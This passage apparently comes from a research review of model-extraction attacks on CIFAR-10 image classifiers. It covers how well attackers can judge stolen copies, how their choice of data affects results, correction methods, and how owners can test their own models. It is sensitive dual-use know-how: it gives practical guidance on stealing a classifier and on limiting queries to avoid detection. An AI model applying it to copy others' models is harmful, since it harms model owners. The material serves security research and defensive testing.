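### Pre-training on ImageNet

Another overlap remains after removing the CIFAR-10 images. The ResNet copies started from parameters trained on ImageNet, and the attacker's CINIC-10 pictures also come from ImageNet. Some copies may therefore have learned from larger versions of the same photographs before the attack began. Darlow and colleagues chose CINIC-10's ImageNet pictures from the Fall 2011 release and do not report how many are also in the smaller set that developers commonly use for pre-training.

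This familiarity would raise the validation score on CINIC-10 and make the underestimate smaller. Pre-training also gives a copy general knowledge of real photographs, which should raise its test score whatever data the attacker uses. A higher test score would make the underestimate with CINIC-10 larger and the overestimate with generated images smaller.

The SimpleNet copies had no pre-training. With SimpleNet as the target, validation with CINIC-10 underestimated how well they worked by about as much as it did for the ResNet copies, so pre-training is unlikely to have caused the underestimate. Validation with generated images overestimated the SimpleNet copies by about twice as much as the ResNet copies, which fits the idea that pre-training supplied some of the variety the generated images lacked. But SimpleNet also has a different design, so pre-training may not be the only reason for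 the difference.

Oliynyk and colleagues raise a similar concern about an earlier attack, in which the pre-training data overlapped with the target's training data and gave the attacker an extra advantage. In their own experiment, however, the attacker's data share a source with the pre-training data.

### Two of the four combinations

Difficulty and distance can vary separately, which gives four kinds of attacker's data. The study covers roughly two of them.

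| | Nearer to the original data | Farther from the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Harder | CINIC-10: score too low | Not tested, for example generated pictures of cluttered scenes |
| Easier | Not tested, for example the easiest CIFAR-10 images | Stable Diffusion images: score too high |

Difficulty and distance from the original data both change between the two datasets, so we can't tell from their scores which one matters. Calling CINIC-10 "nearer" is also imprecise, since CIFAR-10 classifiers make many mistakes on it. The main evidence that it is nearer is that copies trained on it work better than copies trained on the generated images, but that again means inferring a property of the data from the result of the attack.

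An independent measure of distance would need to be chosen carefully. Darlow and colleagues found that the colour intensities of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures have very similar distributions, so comparing colours would make the two collections look almost identical. A classifier trained to tell the collections apart might rely on traces of how each team shrank its pictures, and those traces may have little effect on how well a model recognises a cat.

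Unrelated pictures are harder to place in the table because they have no correct CIFAR-10 label. N3 and usable information are therefore undefined for them unless the target model's answers are used as labels. Oliynyk and colleagues do not settle whether their conclusion about complexity holds for such data.

### An experiment to separate them

A researcher could test the effect of difficulty alone within CIFAR-10. They would train the target on a random half of the 50,000 training images and give the attacker the other half. The attacker needs separate images because a target labels nearly all of its own training images correctly, even hard ones, which would hide the effect.

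Ethayarajh and colleagues also define usable information for a single example, which allows the researcher to sort the attacker's images by difficulty. If $g'$ is the model trained with images and $g$ the one trained with blank inputs, the score of image $x$ with true label $y$ is

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'(y \mid x) - \log_2 g(y).$$

With ten equally common classes, an image scores 3.0 bits if the model gives its true label a probability of 80%, and −1.0 bits if the model gives it 5%. To score each image with a model that has not trained on it, the researcher could train a model on four fifths of the attacker's half, score the remaining fifth, and repeat until every image has a score.

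The attacker would then run three attacks, one each on the hardest, middle and easiest third of the images, with about 6,300 images for training and 2,000 for validation each time. A fourth attack, on a random third, would serve as a control, and its gap should be near zero. If the attacker underestimates the copy with the hardest third and overestimates it with the easiest, difficulty can produce both errors without a change of source. Sorting by difficulty still changes the distribution somewhat, since the easiest third may contain few cluttered pictures.

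The researcher should score the images with several models other than the target. Otherwise, "hard" could just mean the images that this target gets wrong. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, scores from different models correlated above 0.80 on one text dataset but only at 0.40 to 0.65 on another. Some of the lowest-scoring examples were mislabelled, so the researcher would need to check the hardest third by hand.

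To test the effect of distance, the researcher could score the difficulty of CINIC-10's ImageNet pictures with networks trained on CINIC-10, then select a set as difficult as CIFAR-10. If difficulty were the cause, the underestimate should nearly disappear on this set. The benchmark comparison above suggests that most of it would remain.

Breadth needs its own test, and Pope and colleagues offer a way to control it. They fixed most of the random numbers that BigGAN turns into pictures, leaving between 16 and 128 free to vary. An attacker could train copies on narrower and broader sets made this way and see whether the overestimate shrinks as variety grows. Pope and colleagues also raised the dimension of CIFAR-10 by adding noise to its images, but that would work less well here because noise makes pictures both harder to classify and less like the originals.

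## Can the attacker correct the estimate?

The attacker needs some information about the original data to correct a validation score. A few hundred original images are enough to measure the error directly. Without them, the attacker has to infer the error from how the attacker's data differs from the original data, or from how other models behave on both.

Oliynyk and colleagues compare the two scores but do not try to correct the estimate. The statistical methods below come from research on ordinary classifiers that receive new kinds of input after training. Applying them to stolen copies is an inference, as are the calculations from the CIFAR-10 scores.

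### Measuring on a few original images

Suppose the retailer's attacker downloads 200 photographs from the public catalogue, sends them to the classifier and compares its answers with the copy's. If the copy's true fidelity on the catalogue is 88%, the sampling error is about ±4.5 points. An attacker who had measured 76% on home snapshots would see that the earlier figure was much too low. With only 50 photographs, the sampling error would be about ±9 points, barely small enough to reveal the 12-point error.

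Such a sample could also have prevented the wrong choice of dataset in the CIFAR-10 experiments. With SimpleNet as the target and 45,000 queries, the copy trained on CINIC-10 scored about 9 points higher on the test images than the one trained on generated images, even though its validation score was lower. If the attacker had tested both copies on 200 original images, the CINIC-10 copy would have scored higher about 99% of the time, or about 89% of the time with 50 images. These figures hold if the two copies' errors are independent. In practice, both copies tend to fail on the same hard images, which makes the comparison more reliable.

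Two hundred images are too few to rank close candidates. Let $u$ be the share of images on which only the first copy agrees with the target, and $v$ the share on which only the second does. The standard error of the difference between their fidelities is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{u + v - (u - v)^2}{n}}.$$

If the copies' true fidelities are 88% and 86%, with $u = 7\%$ and $v = 5\%$, the standard error of the estimated difference on 200 images is 2.4 points, more than the 2-point difference itself. The attacker would need about 1,150 images to narrow the 95% range to ±2 points.

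The sample also has to resemble the data on which the attacker wants the copy to work. If the retailer trained the classifier on the downloaded photographs, the classifier probably labels nearly all of them correctly, and copies match a target's correct answers more often than its mistakes. On images that the target always got right, the copy of SimpleNet made with 45,000 CINIC-10 images would have a fidelity of about 92% instead of 88%.

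### Finding out what the original data look like

Many target models work on private data rather than public data such as a shop's catalogue. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that an attack's success depends more on the attacker's access to original data than on how the attacker chooses queries. They estimate that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of resembling a CIFAR-10 classifier's original data, so an attacker cannot expect to find such data by sending random images.

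They illustrate the problem with a classifier that separates two classes by a straight line. Only inputs between 20 and 80 on one axis matter for its task, but the attacker can query anywhere from 0 to 100 and does not know which part is relevant. If the boundary bends outside that part, the attacker has to learn the bends too, because the answers don't show that they are irrelevant. Not knowing the relevant range would also distort validation, since an attacker who scored a copy evenly from 0 to 100 would give 40% of the weight to inputs that don't matter.

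If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker could look for images on which the target is confident. Shafran and colleagues use confidence as a simple detector of original data. However, images that are easy for the target would also pass this test, so a validation set chosen this way would probably give too high an estimate.

### Reweighting the validation images

An attacker who knows roughly what the original data contain can give more weight to validation images that resemble them. This is called importance weighting. Let $p_O(x)$ and $p_V(x)$ be the probabilities of image $x$ in the original data and in the attacker's data. The fidelity on original data is then the average

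$$F_O = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim V}\left[\frac{p_O(x)}{p_V(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x) = \hat f(x)\}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ is 1 if the two models agree and 0 if they don't.

Suppose 60% of the home snapshots have a cluttered background, compared with 5% of catalogue photographs. The copy agrees with the classifier on 65% of cluttered snapshots and 90% of plain ones, so its validation fidelity is 75%. Reweighting to the catalogue's proportions gives

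$$0.05 \times 65\% + 0.95 \times 90\% = 88.75\%.$$

The attacker could make this correction without any original images, just by knowing that catalogue photographs usually have plain backgrounds. But the correction accounts only for clutter, so the forecast may still be wrong if catalogue photographs also have better lighting.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes two conditions under which importance weighting gives the correct accuracy. First, an image must have the same chance of each label in both collections. This holds for fidelity if the target always gives the same answer to the same image. It can fail for accuracy, for example because CINIC-10 labels some cows as deer. Second, the attacker's collection must cover every kind of image in the original data.

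The second condition is a serious problem for generated images. If the generator never draws a cat half hidden behind a chair, the attacker has no such image to give more weight to. Reweighting therefore can't correct the part of the overestimate that comes from kinds of images that are missing.

Rare images cause a milder version of the same problem. In the example above, 5,000 snapshots would give about as precise a forecast as 2,200 equally weighted ones. If only 50 of the snapshots (1%) had plain backgrounds, the forecast would depend almost entirely on those 50 and would be only about as precise as one from 55 equally weighted snapshots.

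In practice, the attacker would have to estimate the weights. Garg and colleagues tested a version that groups images by the classifier's confidence. Its average error was 5.7 points on newly collected CIFAR-10 test images and 10.2 points on artificially corrupted ones.

### Using the target's advertised accuracy

Another correction uses the formula that splits fidelity into matches on the target's correct answers and matches on its mistakes. An attacker with true labels can measure both matching rates on the validation images. If the provider advertises the target's accuracy on its own data, the attacker can combine that figure with the two rates to forecast the copy's fidelity.

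This correction works only if both rates stay the same on the original data. That may be roughly true for CINIC-10, but it isn't true for generated images. For the largest attack on SimpleNet with generated images, the correction would raise the estimate from 91% to about 93%, although the true fidelity is 79%.

### Using the copy's confidence

Garg and colleagues propose a method for people who have plenty of unlabelled images from the new distribution. It also needs a classifier and labelled validation data. An attacker would apply it to the copy, whose confidence scores are always available.

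The attacker first measures the copy's error rate on the validation images, say 24%, and then chooses a threshold so that the copy's confidence falls below it on 24% of those images. If the copy's confidence falls below the same threshold on 13% of catalogue photographs, the attacker forecasts a 13% error rate, or 87% accuracy. To forecast fidelity, the attacker would count disagreements with the target as errors, a variation that Garg and colleagues did not test.

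The forecasts were often close, with an average error of 2.9 points on newly collected CIFAR-10 images and 3.9 on corrupted ones. They were worse when a class included kinds of object missing from the training data, as would happen if a classifier learned "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognise others. On four datasets built to test this, the average error was 4 to 10 points for familiar kinds of object and 7 to 18 for new ones. A copy trained on generated images probably has the same problem, because those images leave out much of what the original data contain.

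Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can predict accuracy under every possible change in the data. Even an attacker with complete knowledge of their own labelled data and of the original images would still have to assume something about how labels relate to images in the original data.

Unlike most developers, an attacker can get around this result by using the target to label the original images. With 1,000 of these images and enough queries, the attacker can measure a fidelity of 88% to within ±2 points, without any assumption about confidence. The threshold method makes up for missing labels, so it would help mainly if the attacker had run out of queries or the provider had closed the account. An attacker is more likely to be short of original images than of labels.

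### A line between the two scores

If validation and test scores follow a stable relationship, an attacker who knows it can convert one into the other. Miller and colleagues found such relationships after putting accuracies on the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for this conversion, the relationship is

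$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{test score}) = \alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{validation score}) + \beta.$$

The slope $\alpha$ and the intercept $\beta$ depend on the two collections. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, classifiers stayed on the same line when they had fewer training examples, different settings or less training time. Those classifiers learned from CIFAR-10 images with their true labels, while the attacker's copies learn from other images with the target's answers.

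The published fidelity scores allow a rough test on real copies. A line fitted to the five ResNet-18 copies of SimpleNet trained on CINIC-10 has a slope of 2.37 and an intercept of −0.47. The table shows this line's predictions for copies of the other two targets, using only their validation fidelity.

| Queries | ResNet-34 from scratch: forecast | Actual | ResNet-34 pre-trained: forecast | Actual |
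|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73.1% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 73.4% |
| 5,000 | 82.1% | 82.2% | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 10,000 | 85.6% | 84.7% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| 20,000 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 95.4% | 89.1% |
| 45,000 | 91.1% | 89.6% | 96.7% | 91.8% |

For the target trained from scratch, the forecasts are within 2 points, whereas the uncorrected scores were 4 to 12 points too low. For the pre-trained target, the forecasts are 5 to 9 points too high, about as far off as the uncorrected scores. No single conversion could work for all three targets, because each has a copy with a validation fidelity of about 72.2%, but the test fidelities of those copies are 83.2%, 82.2% and 73.4%.

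Fitting the line also required five scores on the original data, which a real attacker would not have. An attacker could fit a line on another task for which they have both kinds of data, then hope that it applies to the real target. But the line failed on the pre-trained target even though the task and the attacker's images were unchanged, which makes it less likely that a line from a different task would work.

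With generated images, using a fitted line to predict test fidelity from validation fidelity would also magnify sampling error. As the number of queries grew, the test fidelity of the SimpleNet copies rose about six times as much as their validation fidelity, so a sampling error of ±0.8 points in validation fidelity would become an error of about ±5 points in the predicted test fidelity.

### Fitting the line without labels

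*Agreement-on-the-Line* uses the link between agreement and accuracy to estimate the line from unlabelled images. The attacker would train at least three copies on the same collection, measure how often each pair of copies agrees on the validation images and on the original images, and fit a line to these agreement rates. The attacker would then use the line to forecast each copy's accuracy on the original images from its validation accuracy.

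The method's average error was 1.1 points on one new CIFAR-10 test set and 3.9 on another. The networks can also be checkpoints saved during a single training run, which gave an average error of 2.2 points on the first test set, so an attacker could use the method without training more copies.

The method also includes a check. If the agreement scores do not fall close to a line, the accuracy scores probably don't either, and the attacker should not trust the forecast. On two datasets that failed this check, photographs from wildlife cameras and images of tissue from different hospitals, the average error was about 5 points.

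An attacker still needs original images for all of this, and could again send them to the target. The line also comes from networks trained on the same data. A copy and its target learned from different data, so the line cannot be applied directly to the agreement between them. It would forecast the copy's accuracy rather than its fidelity to the target.

### When the two scores are unrelated or opposed

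Even the direction of the relationship is uncertain for some data. In the hospital dataset, Miller and colleagues found classifiers with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals that scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on a new hospital, so nobody could have predicted the second score from the first.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report cases where models with higher scores on familiar data did worse on new data. They warn that in such cases, researchers who choose models by their scores on familiar data will miss the ones that do best on new data.

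One explanation involves wrong labels. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which the location was a misleading clue to the label. When they also added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks until they had memorised every label, the networks that were more accurate on familiar images were less accurate on new ones. The two accuracies rose together when there were no wrong labels and, less closely, when the networks did not memorise all the wrong labels, for example because training stopped early.

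Their theoretical explanation is that memorising wrong labels makes a classifier rely on many features irrelevant to the task. Each feature may have little effect on familiar data, but the effects add up if new data change many of them in an unfavourable direction. In their simulations, more training data raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on new data.

A substitute also learns from the target's wrong labels. If SimpleNet is about 67.5% accurate on CINIC-10, as the fidelity scores suggest, about a third of the attacker's labels are wrong. But these mistakes are not random, so a copy can learn some of their pattern, and matching them counts towards fidelity. The CIFAR-10 results do not show a general reversal, since test fidelity rose with every increase in the number of CINIC-10 queries. Wrong labels are probably a greater risk for an attacker who wants an accurate copy and trains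 it until it fits every answer. Stopping early, as Pal and colleagues do, should reduce that risk.

### Choosing a copy without knowing its score

An attacker who only wants to pick the best of several copies does not need to know the line's slope and intercept, as long as copies with higher validation scores usually have higher test scores.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments with SimpleNet as the target and 45,000 queries, ResNet-18 had the highest validation fidelity of the substitute designs in the tuning runs on all three collections. But ResNet-34 was slightly better on the test images each time.

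| Attacker's data | Test fidelity of the chosen design | Test fidelity of the best design | Loss from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.71% | 91.95% | 0.2 points |
| CINIC-10 | 87.83% | 88.49% | 0.7 points |
| Artificial | 78.78% | 80.88% | 2.1 points |

The attacker would therefore have picked a nearly optimal design with CINIC-10, despite underestimating its fidelity by about 12 points. With generated images, the choice would have sacrificed more fidelity, and it would have depended on luck because the validation scores of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 differed by 0.02 points, or one image in 5,000. In every case, the attacker would at least have avoided SimpleNet, the worst design, which was 10 points worse than ResNet-18 with generated images.

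These are three comparisons against one target, and in each, all the copies learned from the same collection. Validation scores are much less reliable for comparing copies that learned from different collections, so even a small original sample would be most useful there. An attacker without one could use validation scores to choose the design and settings within each collection, but would need some other reason to prefer one collection over another.

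## Choosing data for an attack or for a security test

Published attacks provide some guidance on which image collection to use. The choice matters both to attackers and to owners who attack their own model to test its security, because the result depends heavily on the images used to train the copy.

### What each kind of data achieved

The table gives test fidelity in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, for ResNet-18 copies made with 45,000 queries.

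| Target | CIFAR-10 (original) | CINIC-10 | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.71% | 87.83% | 78.78% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.40% | 89.64% | 77.28% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 95.44% | 91.76% | 74.00% |

Using CINIC-10 instead of the original data costs the attacker a little under 4 points. Using generated images costs 13 to 21.

The collections can also be compared by how many original images would produce an equally good copy. For all three targets, copies trained on 45,000 CINIC-10 images score between those trained on 5,000 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Copies trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images reach 81% to 83%, which is higher than copies trained on 45,000 generated images reach for any target. So few original images are enough partly because these copies were pre-trained on ImageNet. A SimpleNet copy of SimpleNet starts from random parameters, and it reaches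 only 50% with 1,000 original images, compared with 68% with 45,000 generated ones.

An owner who tests with the wrong data could also misjudge which model to deploy. With original images or CINIC-10, a ResNet-18 copies the pre-trained ResNet-34 more faithfully than it copies the other two targets, but with generated images it copies that model least faithfully. A company that tested only with generated images would conclude that the pre-trained model resists theft best, although an attacker with real photographs could copy it most closely. A test that used only SimpleNet copies made with 45,000 queries would also make the pre-trained model look safer than it is, because those copies have their lowest fidelity against it with every kind of data.

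### Is harder data better?

Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to use data at least as complex as the original data, and suggest judging relative complexity by comparing validation and test scores. The model's owner can make this comparison, but an attacker without original data cannot. If the attacker compares only validation scores across collections, the generated images look best, contrary to this advice.

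The evidence supports a weaker version of the advice. CIFAR-10 gave better copies than the harder CINIC-10 in all 45 combinations of copy design, target and query budget, so extra difficulty was no advantage over having the right data. The experiments do show that one easier collection worked worse than one harder collection, but a preference for data that resemble the original, or for varied data, would predict the same order.

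Difficulty may also matter less when the attacker has few queries. Someone learning to recognise birds from five photographs probably learns more from clear pictures of common birds than from blurred ones of rare species. After thousands of clear pictures, they gain little from another and may learn more from an unusual one. If copies learn the same way, harder data should become more useful as the number of queries grows.

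The published scores partly fit this idea. With 1,000 queries, ResNet-18 copies trained on CINIC-10 have 3 to 6 points more test fidelity than those trained on generated images, and with 45,000 queries they have 9 to 18 points more. But CINIC-10 is already ahead at the smallest budget, so the scores don't support choosing the easier collection even then. Running attacks at several budgets with only the hardest or only the easiest CIFAR-10 images would test the idea more directly.

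### Attacks with unrelated images

Oliynyk and colleagues limit their advice to data on the same subject as the original data and say it needs further study for unrelated images. Many earlier attacks used such images, some with great success.

In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers for three tasks. For object recognition, they used nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and compared two image collections. One was STL-10, a smaller set of photographs of the same nine kinds of object. The other combined images from two general collections, about 3.3 million from ImageNet and 123,000 from COCO. The next table gives accuracy on each task's test images, averaged over classes.

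| Task | Target | Copy from unrelated images | Copy from same-subject images | Copy from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.3% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| Facial expressions | 88.7% | 83.0% | 83.4% | 87.4% |
| Pedestrian crossings in satellite images | 95.8% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 95.1% |

For objects, the unrelated images produced a better copy than the same-subject ones, but Oliynyk and colleagues put the query budget at 3.4 million for the unrelated images and 269,000 for the same-subject ones. Some of the unrelated images may also show the same subjects. CINIC-10's creators found many pictures of CIFAR-10's classes in ImageNet, so a large sample of ImageNet probably includes many cats, ships and lorries.

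Correia-Silva and colleagues also copied a commercial service, Microsoft's Emotion API, which identified facial expressions. The service was only 35.1% accurate on their test images. A copy trained on its answers to 65,660 pictures of faces reached 35.4%, while one trained on its answers to 3.4 million unrelated images reached 34.1%. They put the cost of the answers at $6.57 for the faces and $342.07 for the unrelated images, about 50 times as much. These results are weak evidence about how to steal a good model, because the service itself did so badly on the test.

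*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, 2019) also aims to copy a model's function while assuming less about what the attacker knows. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) studies the same attack with an attacker who doesn't know the target's task or what its classes mean. The attacker samples images from ImageNet and starts from a public pre-trained network.

Results of such attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers are hard to compare because the attackers had different budgets and got different kinds of answers. The table below lists some results, mostly from a comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues. It also includes the result of one of their own attacks, which used CINIC-10.

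| Attack | Attacker's data | Queries | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correia-Silva and colleagues | Unrelated | 3.4 million | Labels | 94.0% accuracy |
| *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* | Unrelated | 100,000 | Confidence scores | 88.2% accuracy |
| *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* | Unrelated | 100,000 | Labels | 53.6% accuracy |
| Pal and colleagues | Unrelated | 10,000 | Confidence scores | 77.3% fidelity |
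| Pal and colleagues | Unrelated | 10,000 | Labels | 64.2% fidelity |
| Pal and colleagues | Unrelated | 120,000 | Labels | 85.0% fidelity |
| Oliynyk and colleagues | CINIC-10 | 10,000 | Labels | 86.0% fidelity |

The comparison lists confidence scores for the *Copycat CNN* attack, but Correia-Silva and colleagues describe a target that returns only class labels.

The last attack reached slightly higher fidelity with 10,000 CINIC-10 images than Pal and colleagues did with 120,000 unrelated ones. The targets, copies and training methods were different, so the 12-to-1 ratio is only a rough indication. Yan and colleagues (2023) provide a fairer comparison because they used 8,000 label-only queries with both kinds of data. According to the same list, their copies reached 59.9% fidelity with original data and 32.2% with unrelated data.

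An attacker who uses unrelated images seems to benefit greatly from confidence scores. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, replacing scores with labels lowered the copy's accuracy by about 35 points, probably because a label gives little information about an image that fits none of the classes. If the retailer's classifier labels a volcano a lamp, the label alone is nearly meaningless, but the scores might also show that the classifier rated "shoe" as more likely than "chair". The success of *Copycat CNN* suggests that an attacker can make up for the missing scores with millions of queries. A result obtained with confidence scores may therefore not apply to an owner's service if it returns only labels.

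### How much original data the attacker already has

Shafran and colleagues tested how much an attack's success depends on original data the attacker already has. Their CIFAR-10 target was 95.54% accurate. Attackers queried it using only a random subset of its training images and received confidence scores. The copy was 79.21% accurate when they used 10% of the images and 92.09% accurate when they used 50%.

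The attacker then received extra images from other sources, so that the total number of queries always equalled the size of the original training set. The extra images were random noise, photographs of house numbers, or photographs from CIFAR-100. Another test used a data-free attack with 20 million generated queries. These methods could improve the copy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the original data, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it.

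When attackers had original data, copies trained on the target's confidence scores, on its labels alone, and on the true labels all performed about equally well. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the target serves mainly as a labelling service for such attackers, and often not the cheapest one. They estimate that human annotators would label all of CIFAR-10 for $2,000 to $2,400. An attack with 20 million queries would save money only if each answer cost less than $0.00012, whereas an attack with 3,000 original images would break even at $0.80 per answer.

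A provider's prices can change that conclusion. The figures in *Copycat CNN* imply that Microsoft charged about $0.0001 per answer. At that price, 20 million queries would cost $2,000. Shafran and colleagues also acknowledge that labels for medical images may cost far more than labels for pictures of cats and ships.

True and stolen labels may no longer perform equally well when the images come from another source. Correia-Silva and colleagues trained a network on STL-10 images and tested it on the CIFAR-10 test images. It reached 82.1% accuracy when trained with STL-10's own labels and 90.0% when trained with the target's answers. The target's answers may have contained information about CIFAR-10 that the true labels did not, but the experiment doesn't show the reason for the difference.

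Shafran and colleagues argue that researchers often exaggerate the practical threat from these attacks, because the attacker needs much the same data as the owner. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the attacks probably endanger owners more than earlier work had shown. They disagree partly about which data an attacker can get. Shafran and colleagues did not test any dataset built around CIFAR-10's ten classes, such as CINIC-10. With 45,000 such images and label-only answers, ResNet-18 copies reached 88% to 91% accuracy without any original data. The attacker still has to know the classes and find suitable pictures. This is easy for cats and ships but could be very hard for X-rays or photographs of faulty machine parts, so the threat to one classifier is weak evidence of the threat to another.

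### Larger copies and better-chosen queries

The best design for the copy depends partly on the attacker's data. Oliynyk and colleagues advise matching the copy's size to those data rather than to the target, and using a larger network when the data are harder or more plentiful. As a check on this advice, the table gives the test fidelity of their ResNet-34 copies minus that of their smaller ResNet-18 copies, calculated from their published scores and averaged over the three targets.

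| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.0 | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| 5,000 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | −0.1 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| 20,000 | +0.4 | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| 45,000 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +1.5 |

The larger network does help more when there is more data. For all three collections, it is behind or roughly level with the smaller one at 5,000 queries and ahead at 20,000 and above. The evidence about difficulty is mixed. At 1,000 queries, the larger network does best on CINIC-10, as the advice predicts. But at 45,000 queries, it gains most on the generated images, which are supposed to be the easiest. Most of these differences are small, and each is an average over only three pairs of copies, so they could change if the researchers repeated the experiment.

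Choosing images carefully can matter more than choosing between the two networks. Oliynyk and colleagues adapted the active learning method of Pal and colleagues, in which the attacker uses the current copy to choose the next images to query. In their version, the attacker looks for images near the boundaries between the copy's classes, where a small change to an image would alter the copy's answer, and sends a varied subset of them to the target. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much active learning changed the test fidelity of ResNet-18 copies trained on generated images.

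| Queries | SimpleNet | ResNet-34, from scratch | ResNet-34, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| 5,000 | −0.2 | +3.1 | −2.2 |
| 10,000 | +3.3 | +5.2 | +5.0 |
| 20,000 | +1.2 | +2.6 | +4.5 |

The method helps consistently at 10,000 queries or more. Against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, 10,000 chosen images gave 78.55% fidelity, compared with 77.28% for 45,000 images without active learning. Against the pre-trained target, the figures were 75.61% and 74.00%. For SimpleNet, the larger random set was still better.

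Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that with a small budget, the first copy is too poor a guide to which images would be valuable. This fits the idea that difficult examples help only after a model has been trained on enough ordinary ones. But active learning also selects for variety, so difficulty may not be the cause. Another method, which queries the target with images slightly altered to make the copy misclassify them, had less consistent results. It lowered fidelity against SimpleNet at every budget, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't make images useful.

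These results mean that an owner who tests a model by attacking it with random queries can underestimate the threat, especially with generated images, where many queries may be nearly redundant.

### Designing the security test

In their 2025 guidelines, Oliynyk and colleagues ask researchers to begin by stating exactly what the attacker knows and can do: the attacker's data, the query budget including validation queries, the kind of answer the target returns, whether the attacker knows the target's architecture, and which models are pre-trained and on what. They sort attacks into 24 categories by data, type of answer and knowledge of the architecture, and recommend comparing only attacks in the same category. This greatly reduces the evidence for any one comparison. The largest category contains at most 11 of the 47 papers on image classifiers, and a quarter of the categories contain none.

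The guidelines allow different kinds of data for different tests. According to them, attacks that assume more, such as access to the original data, are more useful for estimating the worst case when testing a defence. The guidelines also say that problem-domain data may be the most practical choice for a real attacker targeting an image classifier, and they encourage more work on it.

It would make sense for an owner to run both kinds of test. The retailer could first attack its classifier with catalogue photographs and a pre-trained copy, then repeat the attack with home snapshots. Both tests should use the kind of answers the real service returns and no more queries than a customer could send. A test with original data shows the worst case only for attackers who send a similar number of queries. The *Copycat CNN* results suggest that an attacker who can send millions of other images may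 do better than one with a few thousand original ones. Generated images are a useful third test if an attacker would struggle to find real pictures, but a poor copy from that test should not reassure an owner whose subject is easy to photograph.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracy and fidelity, along with the target's own accuracy for comparison. In one of their earlier attacks, a ResNet-18 trained on SimpleNet's labels for 45,000 original images had an accuracy of 95.28%, compared with SimpleNet's 91.76%, so the copy would be better than the original for an attacker who wants to sell a rival service. Its fidelity of 91.71%, reported alone, would suggest an imperfect copy.

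Under the guidelines, researchers should also leave a standard test set unmodified, because using part of it for the attack makes results harder to compare. The advice to check for images shared with the target's data applies to owners too. Some earlier teams removed the shared images or classes, while others kept them and reported how many there were. An owner with private data can search the attacker's collection for copies and near-copies of their own pictures. If the retailer's "home snapshots" include photographs that customers copied from the catalogue, a test meant to be realistic will partly use original data.

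The guidelines do not ask researchers to publish the attacker's validation score next to the test score, but there are good reasons to. Researchers often compute the validation score already to choose their settings, so publishing it adds little work. Suppose the retailer's test with snapshots gives a fidelity of 86% on catalogue photographs and 74% on held-out snapshots. An owner should judge the possible damage by the 86%, even though the attacker would see only the 74%, because the attacker might use the copy anyway, or find a few catalogue photographs and discover how good it is. Publishing both scores for many tasks and collections would also show how often attackers underestimate or overestimate their copies outside CIFAR-10.

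## Does the same gap appear with adversarial examples and language models?

Some attackers train a copy only to prepare adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the target misclassifies them. They can test these inputs on the target directly, so they depend less on a validation score. A language model gives open-ended answers, so an attacker who copies one can't score the copy by counting matching labels. Scoring it by human approval can be misleading.

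### Testing the attack on the target

Suppose an attacker wants the retailer's classifier to mistake mugs for something else. They train a copy of it, alter 100 of their own snapshots until the copy gets them wrong, and send the altered snapshots to the retailer's classifier. If it misclassifies 70 of them, the measured transferability is 70%, give or take 9 points. The attacker doesn't need catalogue photographs for this, because they want to fool the classifier on pictures like their own.

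Testing an attack on the target model uses up queries and can expose the attacker. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, warn that a large number of queries makes an attack easy to detect. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, write that attacks which refine each image through extensive querying are often infeasible in practice. If a service closes the account after one failed attempt, the attacker has to judge the attack by its success on the copy, which can be misleading.

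An attacker who can retry may accept a low success rate. If each altered image has a 16% chance of fooling the target and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is $1 - 0.84^{10}$, or about 83%. But on average about eight of the ten attempts would fail, and the target's owner might notice them.

### Copies made from hand-drawn digits

Oliynyk and colleagues credit Papernot's team with first showing that an attacker can steal a copy of a model and use it to make adversarial examples for the original. The team attacked a handwritten-digit classifier, about 95% accurate, that it had trained through MetaMind, an online service that hid the model's design and returned only labels.

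The team made two copies. One started from 150 test images in MNIST, the collection whose training images they had used for the target. The other started from 100 digits they drew with a laptop trackpad. For each, they repeatedly added altered versions of the images, had the target label them, and retrained the copy.

| Starting images | Copy's accuracy on MNIST test images | Transferability |
|---|---|---|
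| 150 MNIST images | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 hand-drawn digits | 67.00% | 78.72% |

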